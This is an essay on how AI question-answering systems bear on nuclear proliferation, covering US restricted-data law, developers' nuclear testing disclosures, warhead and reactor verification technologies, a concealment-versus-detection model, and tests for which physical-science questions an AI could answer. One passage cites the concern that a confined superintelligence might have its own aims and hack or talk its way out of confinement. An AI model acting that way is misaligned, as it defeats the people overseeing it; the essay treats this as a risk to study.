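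That estimate seems too confident because it relies heavily on one preliminary decision that binds no other court and was never tested on appeal. The magazine's editors in that case had also read the article they wanted to print, whereas an AI company usually hasn't read an answer before the user receives it. A court would have to decide whether the company had communicated the information, and whether a general warning about future models counts as knowing about a particular answer. A company that had screened conversations with the NNSA's help could reasonably say it had tried to prevent the disclosure.

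How a company releases a model could also matter. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if the company keeps the model on its own servers and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would count as restricted data. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the weights themselves might count as restricted data. Restricting them would be difficult in practice, as the Wisconsin newspaper shows, because a court order cannot recall what people already have.

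The rule also complicates testing. A company that got a weapon design out of its own model might have created restricted data. It would also struggle to recognise the design as restricted, since the information needed for comparison is secret. Both problems are reasons to leave the testing to a government agency. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers could use, because private conversations with officials may work only for a handful of big companies.

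They also point out that the federal law may override state rules on the same subject, such as parts of a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. They end by questioning secrecy itself. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. They suggest that if AI lets an average person do something similar, governments may do better to focus on the later steps.

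### What the Frontier Model Forum found

Getting nuclear material is the obvious later step, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. The Forum concluded in January 2026 that strengthening the physical and computer security of nuclear sites may deserve more attention than testing AI models' capabilities.

The forum had held its workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts at the workshops worried that AI could help an attacker piece together scattered public information about a site, plan an attack or deceive the staff. These abilities are not specific to nuclear technology, and the experts found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful apart from the threat to the sites. A classifier built to recognise weapons development is therefore not the obvious defence against such attacks. Site operators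 may need to publish less, and developers might remove some information from training data, though the forum calls the value of such filtering an open research question.

These findings are expert judgements that nobody has tested by measurement. The workshops also excluded weapons development, partly because the participants could not make much progress on it without classified information, so the findings have little bearing on states. The NNSA's classifier may be more relevant to states, since it is meant to detect weapons development regardless of who is asking.

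### What developers publish about nuclear risk

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the documents they release with new models. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on unclassified questions about nuclear and radiological weapons. One set had 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reactor physics and detecting nuclear material, and another had 87 meant to require expert and tacit knowledge. The company believed that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons, but said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department. That caution was justified because a written test can't measure practical skill.

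In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic said that it ran no nuclear tests of its own and relied on the NNSA, which shared only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Anthropic did not publish the results, and there is no public figure for how much Claude improves people's plans to acquire a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could disclose much more about biology. In one trial described in the same card, people given up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 25 percent on average with basic internet resources and 63 percent with Claude Opus 4.

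Nuclear weapons have since become less prominent in Anthropic's formal policy. In May 2025, its thresholds for stronger safeguards covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table of thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July 2026, lists only chemical and biological weapons. A separate threshold covers AI that could automate the work of large research teams, and it includes energy and weapons development among the fields where such automation could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic's tests for that threshold focus mainly on AI research.

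Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also has long sections on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, but none on nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, opens with the seven things the company considers most important about the model's safety, none of which concerns nuclear weapons. The first is that Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity.

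The NNSA could have tested the models in private, as it did with earlier ones, so the missing section in Anthropic's card doesn't mean that they went untested. Specialists are also still interested in the subject. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that more than 100 of them met at Asilomar in California in April 2026 to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons.

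If nuclear material is the main obstacle, it makes sense for developers to put biology and cybersecurity first when considering small groups, because biological and cyber attacks don't require uranium. This ranking is harder to defend for states that already have uranium, and outsiders can't check how much today's models would help those states.

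## Technologies that help detect and prevent weapons programmes

Developers can screen an AI's answers to limit what it tells someone who may be trying to build a weapon. They could also choose which technologies it works on first. If it improved inspection tools before lasers or reprocessing, other governments might be better at noticing a weapons programme by the time it gave the riskier answers. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

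How much an answer would help depends on what is holding each protective technology back. Sometimes the obstacle is a technical problem, which an answer might solve, and sometimes it is a government that won't cooperate.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It covered deployed strategic weapons but not warheads in storage. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need inspectors who could tell a real warhead from a fake, but the obvious measurements would also reveal secret design information. No state has yet tried to verify dismantlement under an agreement with another state, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026).

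A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed using such proofs to verify warheads. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* (2014) explains the idea with a game. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each holds 37. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, and then counts. He finds 100 marbles in each, so he knows the cups matched. He doesn't learn that they held 37, because Alice would have made the total 100 whatever the number was.

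If the cups held different numbers, Alice could fill each bucket to suit one of them, but she would have to guess which cup Bob would choose for it. She would have a one in two chance of guessing right once, and a one in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row.

To verify a warhead, inspectors compare a weapon they already trust with an item that its owner says is identical. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and leaves a pattern on a set of detectors, rather like an X-ray image. Beforehand, the owner loads the detectors with the reverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead would leave. If the object is genuine, the two patterns add up to the blank image that an empty beam would produce, with the same random variation in the neutron counts. Inspectors could have made up equally good data themselves, so they learn nothing about the design from the real data.

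*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the first demonstration, which used blocks of aluminium and steel. Neutrons were recorded as bubbles in a gel, so there were no detector electronics to tamper with. A matching set of blocks gave the expected blank result, and three altered sets gave unmistakably different ones. A fourth altered set, with one aluminium block in place of a steel one, gave a result that a matching set would produce about once in 77 tests, so a real inspector would have wanted to repeat the measurement.

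Kowitt's team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has since tried a related method on uranium. The device's electronics consist of about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to check by X-ray, and contain no software. Inspectors see only the counts from two parts of the signal that both sides agreed on in advance, while a foil of undisclosed thickness masks the object's properties. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine component, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in a billion tests. The researchers had no plutonium to test, and their samples had much simpler shapes than real components.

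Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the method shows only that objects match, a weakness that better electronics can't fix. A set of identical empty containers would pass. Inspectors therefore need at least one warhead they have other reasons to trust, and they must keep track of it between inspections. In *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties*, a 2024 talk, Goldston would have inspectors pick warheads from the weapons a country has actively deployed. This is sensible, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence.

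The Sandia group also warns that a failed test can expose part of the secret pattern, even if the object was only misaligned. That discourages cheating, but it also gives an honest owner a reason to refuse the test. Researchers without access to secret designs could look for a version that tolerates such mistakes, but the nuclear-armed states would still have to try it on real warheads.

Related work deals with counting warheads rather than examining them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype that lets a country prove its records comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational details.

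### Watching reactors with antineutrinos

Antineutrino detectors, which could reveal the misuse of a fusion plant, could also monitor ordinary fission reactors. The number of antineutrinos a reactor emits rises with its power. Their energies also shift as plutonium builds up in the fuel, because plutonium and uranium split into different mixtures of fragments. A detector nearby could therefore check how much power the reactor had been producing, and give some indication of what was in its core, without relying on the operator's records.

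Antineutrinos rarely interact with matter, which makes them hard to block and hard to detect. Occasionally, one hits a hydrogen nucleus in the detector and produces a positron and a neutron. The positron causes a flash of light at once, and the neutron causes another a moment later when a nucleus absorbs it. Physicists look for these pairs of flashes because most other radiation doesn't produce them.

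Antineutrino detectors can already show whether a reactor is running. At the Angra power station near Rio de Janeiro, a detector records more antineutrino signals when the reactor is on than when it is off, according to *Latin American HECAP Physics Briefing Book 2025* (2026). *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on ⁶Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator* (2025) describes a step towards mobile detectors that inspectors could park above ground. *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) reports a signal from used fuel at the Double Chooz experiment in France. Such measurements may eventually help inspectors confirm that stored fuel is still in place. *Enhancing Angular Sensitivity of Segmented Antineutrino Detectors for Reactor Monitoring* (2026) addresses how to determine which direction the particles came from.

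Distance limits all of these uses. The signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector ten times farther away catches only a hundredth as many antineutrinos. Detectors are therefore much better suited to monitoring a known reactor or fusion plant than to searching for a hidden one. They would not help find a secret enrichment plant either, because centrifuges and lasers separate uranium without splitting it. Physicists have also considered using antineutrinos to monitor explosions, most recently in *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026), but a 2020 paper cited there calls the detectors "impractical" for that purpose. An answerer might design cheaper detectors and better analysis, but it could not make antineutrinos interact more often.

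### Machine learning for inspectors and test monitoring

Inspectors collect more data than they can easily examine, and most of the camera footage shows routine work or no activity. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

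The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built an AI tool to sort such footage, and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is now introducing it. The centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) says that the tool cuts the number of events a person must review by 98 percent "while still spotting everything that matters". An inspector with 10,000 events would review only 200. It is harder to confirm that the other 9,800 contain nothing important, because real diversions are so rare that developers have almost none to test the tool on.

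*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, 2026) describes training a small classifier for each camera and each area of interest, on top of a general vision model. The software selects the most useful training images, and an inspector labels them. This suits safeguards cameras because they record the same scene for long periods. *FATCAT* describes a more general approach, in which large models that handle both text and images speed up the review but a person still judges the results.

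The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* reported in 2025 that AI was already saving effort in video review and data analysis. It also warned that advances in AI might change how weapons spread and so undermine safeguards. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, a list of fundraising priorities, still includes AI tools for advanced analysis.

Test monitoring has a similar problem, because earthquakes vastly outnumber nuclear explosions. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of stations that detect vibrations in the ground, low-frequency sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Allison and Herzog report that the organisation uses machine learning to combine these data and tell explosions from earthquakes. But inspectors can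 visit a suspected test site under the treaty only after it enters into force. Until then, a better classifier could identify a suspected test that nobody has the right to investigate on site.

An answer comes closer to being a finished product in this field than in any other, because whoever answers could write the software itself. Inspectorates would still have to test the software and explain its findings to the governments they accused.

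### Replacing highly enriched uranium

Detection matters less if there is no weapons-grade material to divert. The United States began its campaign to convert research reactors to high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) in 1978. A converted reactor still needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235, so if its share falls from 90 percent to 19.75 percent, the fuel must contain about four and a half times as much uranium in total. Engineers have therefore had to develop denser fuels.

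More than 100 research reactors and isotope plants have closed or converted from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium. Ghana and Nigeria, for example, converted small Chinese-built reactors in 2017 and 2018 and sent the old fuel back to China. Some of the most powerful research reactors in the United States and Europe have had to wait for denser fuel. An answerer could suggest candidate fuels, but fuel makers would still have to irradiate and examine samples, which takes years.

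Medical isotope production was another reason highly enriched uranium stayed in civilian use. Doctors use technetium-99m in tens of millions of scans a year. It comes from molybdenum-99, which most producers make by irradiating uranium in a reactor. Half of any batch of molybdenum-99 decays in about 66 hours, so nobody can stockpile it, and producers worried that switching away from highly enriched uranium would reduce output or interrupt supply. A US law enacted in January 2013 provided for a ban on exports of highly enriched uranium for this purpose once enough molybdenum-99 was available without it, and the ban took effect in January 2022. IRE, a major Belgian supplier that had been slow to switch, finished doing so in 2023.

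Converting research reactors to low-enriched uranium fuel is the best-established of the protective technologies, and it works even if inspectors never detect a violation. The dispute over high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) barely affects it, because each research reactor holds so little of the material.

### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog's index compares the progress of concealment and detection:

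index = P − D,

where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection and D is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30. A negative index means that detection is ahead.

They assume that P grows smoothly, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. In the scenario with the slowest growth,

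P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)),

where t is the time in years and 120 is a ceiling that P approaches but never reaches. Detection gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7.

| Year | Evasion (P) | Detection (D) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 |

The sign changes after about 6.3 years, when P reaches 55. The upgrade in year 7 cuts the proliferator's lead from 5 points to 1 but comes too late to reverse it, and the lead then grows again.

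Allison and Herzog also modelled larger and earlier upgrades, worth 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. They then estimated the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years.

| Initial doubling time of P | Ordinary upgrades | Larger, earlier upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

These figures assume that some government attempts a secret programme once every 20 years on average. If more governments tried because concealment had a large advantage, the figures in the fastest scenario would be 76 percent with ordinary upgrades and 59 percent with the larger ones.

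The ten-year limit makes the larger upgrades look better than they are. They raise detection to 82, and in the slowest scenario P passes 82 about four months after the ten years end. The upgrades therefore delay the change of sign by about four years but don't prevent it. In the fastest scenario they delay it by only about four months.

The model's starting values, ceiling, upgrades and rate of attempts are all assumptions. Its growth rates come from other trends, such as the pace of improvement in AI and computer chips. Nobody has shown that a government's ability to hide an enrichment plant doubles whenever AI gets twice as capable. The model also assumes that AI improves concealment continuously but detection only in occasional jumps, even though inspectors can use the same general-purpose AI models. It can't predict which governments, if any, will want a weapon, because it replaces alliances,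 rivalries and domestic politics with a single rate of attempts.

Allison and Herzog find that when P is growing fast, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size would. This result depends less on the exact numbers, and it supports asking for protective technology early, provided that somebody uses it.

### Objections to putting protection first

Better sensors could make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear-armed countries deter attack partly by hiding some of their weapons on submarines or mobile launchers. Software that finds secret enrichment plants in satellite images might also find missiles. A government that feared losing its missiles might build more of them, or prepare to fire them sooner.

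This is a good reason for caution about general-purpose surveillance, but it hardly applies to a detector beside a reactor, a new fuel for a research reactor, or a warhead comparison that needs the owner's consent. Developers could prioritise these. Inspections that both sides accept can also reduce fear. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay Panda (2026) wrote with James McKeon, argues that good verification helps governments avoid planning for the worst case.

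Knowing how a detector works can also help someone hide from it, but this matters less when the method doesn't depend on secrecy. Alice knows every rule of the marble game and still can't cheat reliably, because Bob makes his choice after she has filled the buckets. A reactor emits antineutrinos whether or not its operator understands the detector. Camera-review software is more vulnerable, since a cheat would benefit from knowing its mistakes. Developers could let an answerer help only inspectorates with this software, and keep any analysis of the software's weaknesses confidential.

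Slow adoption is probably the most serious objection. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms may go unused for years because of bureaucracy, commercial secrecy and concerns about sovereignty. If so, an answerer that invented detectors faster would mostly produce more unused designs. Allison and Herzog propose a joint initiative in which governments, inspectorates and technology companies would offer prizes, build prototypes and get useful tools into service quickly. Euratom's adoption of the video tool shows that an inspectorate will adopt AI when doing so saves staff time.

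Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, but still recommends doing the technical preparation before an agreement looks likely. Cold War history provides some support for this. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the two countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of tests.

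Tools that depend on access are vulnerable to a government withdrawing it. Once seals break or cameras come down, inspectors lose their continuous record of activity at a site and can't simply resume monitoring, as a Georgia Tech article on their equipment explains. Iran has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites since 2025, and more sensitive instruments would not restore their access. Replacing highly enriched uranium is less vulnerable to this problem, because a government can't regain the old fuel by expelling inspectors once it has left the country.

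## Which physical-science questions could an AI safely answer?

A developer that works on protective technologies first still has to decide how its AI should respond to questions about lasers, reactor cores or isotopes. Many answers to such questions would help almost nobody build a weapon, and refusing to give them would mean losing cleaner energy and better medicine.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) finds that even an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, presents considerable challenges. One danger is that the system might have aims of its own. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) warned that a superintelligence able only to exchange text with its human gatekeepers might still hack or talk its way out of confinement. Even if the system were honest and had no such aims, people could still misuse its true answers.

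### How the cases compare

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much an advance in each field could add to the weapons capability of a state that already has uranium and engineers.

| Field | Material | Skill | Equipment | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment | Large | Large | Some | Possibly large |
| HALEU, plutonium fuel and reprocessing | Large | Some | Some | Some |
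| Fusion power | Some | Some, mainly from inertial fusion | Little | Little |
| A weapon without fissile material (none known) | Would remove the need | Unknown | Unknown | Large |
| Simulation codes and surrogate models | None | Some | None | Little |
| Battery and explosives chemistry | None | Little | Little | None |
| 3D printing | None | Some | Some | Little |
| AI help with practical problems | None directly | Large | Indirect | Indirect |
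| Building and safely running conventional reactors | Little | Little | None | None |

The main similarity among the cases is that a small group with no uranium would gain much less from every field in the table, except work on the hypothetical weapon that needs no fissile material.

The technologies in the table differ most on fissile material. Laser enrichment is the only existing one that might both supply it and make a plant harder to find. Reprocessing also supplies fissile material, but it needs a reactor and tends to leave traces that outsiders can detect. Fusion plants could produce fissile material if misused, though inspectors with access would notice this fairly easily.

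Skill is a poor way to tell the fields apart, because almost any advanced work in physics or chemistry teaches people something a weapons programme could use. A rule against adding to anyone's skill would forbid most science. Skill matters more when the speciality is scarce and the programme can't hire people who have it.

### Details, ideas and attention

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. Three of the several kinds he identifies apply directly to an AI that answers questions.

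A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. With laser enrichment, the secret engineering is a data hazard, and the news that the method works at industrial scale is an idea hazard. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless options, so a list of the most promising ones is useful to them even if every item on it is in a library.

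Developers who look only for secrets will miss many hazards. An AI that had never been given a classified document could still create an attention hazard by comparing published methods and recommending one.

Bostrom also describes development hazards, where progress in a field gives people new capabilities that turn out badly. He includes medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality, because they might contribute to overpopulation, though he doesn't think this makes them bad on balance. His example shows that "could this ever contribute to harm?" is a useless test, because the answer is nearly always yes. A workable test has to be about a particular kind of help and how much of it the AI's answer would give.

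### Four tests for a question

The comparison suggests four tests for any proposed question.

1. Would the answer make fissile material cheaper or harder to detect, or remove the need for it?
2. Would it replace a scarce team that a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit or train?
3. Would a physical control remain?
4. Could people get the civilian benefit another way?

If the answers to the first two questions are both no, the concern is low. If the answer to the first is yes, the concern is high, unless a strong physical control remains and the civilian benefit has no good substitute. All other cases are mixed. These rules don't add the answers into a score, because several harmless features could then outweigh a cheap new route to fissile material.

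The third test is easy to pass on paper because almost every country has a safeguards agreement, but inspectors have had no access to most Iranian nuclear sites since 2025. An AI's answer can reach any country, so a developer should give most weight to controls that would still work if the host government stopped cooperating, such as a supplier's ability to refuse to sell a rare component.

The fourth test comes from the literature on differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg sorts risk-reducing technologies into three groups: safety technologies, which modify the risky technology; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. An AI's refusal to help with a risky technology does less harm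 if a good substitute exists.

Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, add that this approach works only if somebody can anticipate what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and they think both are sometimes possible. The developer of a question-answering AI has unusual control over timing because it can withhold an answer, but it can't anticipate the effects any more easily than anyone else can.

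### Eight requests

| Request | Concern | Main reason | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better solar cells | Low | They involve no nuclear material or weapons speciality | Methods for finding solar materials can find other materials too |
| Cheaper grid batteries | Low | Voltage, conductivity and cost are of little use to weapons designers | Explosives chemists also want to predict when a material breaks down |
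| Safer conventional reactors | Low | Better accident analysis leaves the fuel unchanged | Safety questions can turn into questions about the core |
| Cheaper reactor construction | Low | A state would still need enrichment or reprocessing | More countries would have used fuel and nuclear engineers |
| Better superconductors | Low | They carry current without resistance, which does not in itself supply fissile material | Such a general-purpose material may have uses nobody has foreseen |
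| Efficient tunable lasers | Mixed | Hospitals and factories need them, but so would a laser enrichment plant | A laser is only one part of a plant, and companies will improve lasers anyway |
| Fusion confinement | Mixed | Magnetic confinement is of little use in weapons, but inertial fusion shares some of their physics | Neither kind gives a state fissile material unless it misuses a plant |
| Isotope separation for medicine | High | The same people and equipment may be able to work on uranium | Patients need scarce isotopes, and many methods may not suit uranium |

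The objections to the first two low marks are weak. A general method for searching through materials is already widely available, and most questions about solar cells and batteries concern properties that only those products need.

The objection about reactor safety is stronger, but a developer can deal with it by limiting the request. An AI can calculate how an existing core would behave in an accident without searching for a different core. If the user asks for a new fuel arrangement, that question needs its own assessment. Cheaper construction deserves its low mark only for conventional reactors, not for fast reactors that run on HALEU or plutonium.

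Some of these marks are more certain than others. Sandberg thinks people can anticipate a technology's effects more easily when the risk comes from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Solar cells improve in small steps, and the risk of isotope separation comes from its defining feature. Superconductors are harder to judge because a sudden discovery could be useful in a great many machines, so their low mark is the most likely of the five to be wrong.

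#### Lasers and fusion

Laser questions are hard to classify because the difference between a harmless one and a worrying one can be a technical detail. A developer would need to know which properties matter for uranium, but publishing a list of them would create an attention hazard. Government specialists could draw up the list and share a version that a company is allowed to use, much as the NNSA did with the indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier. An AI could answer textbook questions about how lasers work without checking them against the list, but it would need to check a request for a complete new design.

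Fusion questions are easier to sort by risk. An AI could help freely with keeping a magnetically confined plasma stable. Detailed questions about compressing fuel pellets need closer review, mainly because the answers might help states that already have nuclear weapons. Successful fusion would also put more tritium and neutrons in civilian hands, but governments can address that with accounting rules and regular checks for uranium. Those rules don't exist yet, but writing them would be better than having an AI refuse to help with fusion.

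#### Medical isotopes

Isotope separation for medicine gets the only high rating because South Korea's laser scientists used some of the same equipment for uranium and for other elements. A developer therefore cannot be confident that an answer about one element will apply only to that element. This rating is the most likely to seem unfair, since doctors have no interest in uranium and a method that suits another element may not suit uranium.

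The high mark applies only to new ways of separating isotopes. Questions about which isotope suits a tumour, how large a dose to give or how to schedule deliveries are harmless. Reactors and particle accelerators make many medical isotopes without a new separation method. If an important isotope did depend on a new method, a government laboratory that already protects classified work could put the question to the AI and decide what to release.

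Secrecy would slow research, and the effect might outlast the restrictions. The United States can impose secrecy on patent applications that threaten national security, and has done so for laser isotope separation. Sandberg reports that such orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view, and that they reduced later invention and commercial use even after officials lifted them.

### A refusal can also inform

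Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some method works. It asks an answerer that always refuses when the method works, and refuses by mistake 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. The answerer refuses. The chance that the method works is now

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69 percent.

The government has learned most of what it wanted to know without receiving an answer. If the AI refused every question about that class of methods, whether or not the methods worked, the estimate would stay at 10 percent.

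Refusals therefore need to depend on the subject of the question rather than on its true answer, which means some harmless questions will go unanswered. It also means that a developer shouldn't let the AI solve the problem first and then judge whether the solution is dangerous, unless the developer can hide the outcome of that judgement.

Bostrom argues that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. A broad rule announced in advance gives away less than a sudden refusal mid-conversation. It still reveals which fields worry the developer, but the concern about isotope separation is already widely known.

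### Harmless answers that combine

The four tests apply to one question at a time, but a patient user can ask many. A set of n answers contains

n(n − 1) / 2

different pairs. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 answers make about 50 million. If one pair in a million were dangerous, the first set would probably contain none and the second would contain about 50. The number of pairs grows roughly a hundredfold when the number of answers grows tenfold, and this leaves out combinations of three or more.

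The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and most unrelated answers would never combine into anything harmful. But the arithmetic shows why a developer can't make a large collection of answers safe just by making each one very unlikely to cause harm. The US government used similar reasoning in 1979, when it objected to a magazine article that combined public facts about the hydrogen bomb.

Screening whole conversations, as Anthropic does for nuclear subjects, addresses part of the problem, but it doesn't stop somebody from using several accounts or combining an answer with one that another user has published. A developer could instead assess a research programme before starting it. An AI that spent a year on solar cells for a known laboratory would produce thousands of related answers, and reviewers could consider them together. This approach suits large civilian projects quite well, but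 it wouldn't work for a public chatbot that answers strangers on every subject.

### General principles with unforeseen uses

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how to make surfaces that did not reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that officials told Ufimtsev the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers later translated his book and used it in the project to build a stealth bomber.

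The censors missed the main use of the theory, even though they had every reason to be careful and it was about radar, whose military importance was obvious. Reviewers judging a new principle in mathematics or materials science would have fewer clues to its uses. All four tests could give the wrong result, because each assumes that somebody knows roughly what the answer would be used for.

A superintelligent answerer might foresee uses much better than the censors. A developer could ask it to list every way a new principle might help a weapons programme, but that list would be one of the most dangerous documents it could produce. Asking only for a rating of low, mixed or high would be safer, provided a few trusted reviewers kept the ratings secret. Nobody could then check the ratings thoroughly, and outsiders would have to take them on trust.

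The fissile-material barrier limits the damage from such mistakes. Ufimtsev's theory helped a country that already knew how to build bombers. An unforeseen use of a general principle would likewise mostly help states with strong industries, unless the principle led directly to fissile material or removed the need for it. That possibility is remote, but its consequences would be serious enough that questions about new ways to release nuclear energy deserve review even when they are asked out of scientific curiosity.

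### The cost of refusing clean energy

Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. The benefits of knowledge may be so large that people invest too little in it, even after allowing for the harm, and ignorance has its own dangers.

Solar power is a good example of how refusing to answer could delay progress. According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total volume shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about 11 percent of the original (0.8¹⁰). Lower prices increase sales, which lowers prices further. An answer that arrived a few years early could speed up this cycle.

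A developer could also misuse the fourth test by refusing to help with reactors because solar power is a substitute, with solar power because fusion is a substitute, and with fusion because reactors are a substitute. Each refusal would seem to sacrifice little, but together they would leave the developer helping with none of the three. The civilian benefit has to be available from something the developer is willing to help with.

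Countries also differ in what they can substitute for nuclear power. A sunny country with plenty of land may not need it, while a cold, crowded one might struggle without it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right of both to peaceful nuclear energy. If the AIs best able to answer nuclear questions belonged to a few American or Chinese companies and refused them all, many governments would see that as another way for powerful countries to keep technology to themselves. Some might then put more effort into programmes that nobody else could observe.

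Given these drawbacks, the marks above look defensible. An AI could answer five of the eight requests with little restriction, and those five cover most of what a country needs for cheap, low-carbon electricity. It could answer the two mixed requests in part. Withholding new separation methods would hurt some patients and companies but would barely slow the move away from fossil fuels, because centrifuges already supply the enriched uranium that reactors use.

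### The cryptography findings of December 2026

AI companies have recently withheld a scientific discovery because of what people might do with it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods, and they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

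Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details helped cryptographers and endangered nobody. The contrast suggests that a developer should withhold an attack when people depend on the thing it would break. Similarly, an AI should withhold the particular nuclear answers that would weaken something people rely on, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, rather than refuse the whole field.

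Newer cryptographic standards do not share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027. The secret has to last only until most users have switched. Bostrom describes this kind of vulnerability as one that closes when a protective technology arrives, but he doubts that any such technology is possible against nuclear explosions. A cheap new route to fissile material, by contrast, would have to stay secret indefinitely, or at least until inspectors had learned to detect it.

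The companies also had to announce that the weaknesses existed, because people wouldn't replace their systems without a reason. That announcement was an idea hazard, since other researchers now know there is something to find. A developer that found a new enrichment method wouldn't need to tell the public.

#### How long a secret would last

Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so others may find them too. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government asked the companies to pause the work, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal it. It is unclear whether every company paused.

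A dangerous answer is harder to withhold when more developers have to agree to withhold it. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the answer is safe to release. If five developers decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With ten, it is 65 percent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse. Developers can reduce it by sharing their reasons before anyone answers, because others are then more likely to challenge a mistake.

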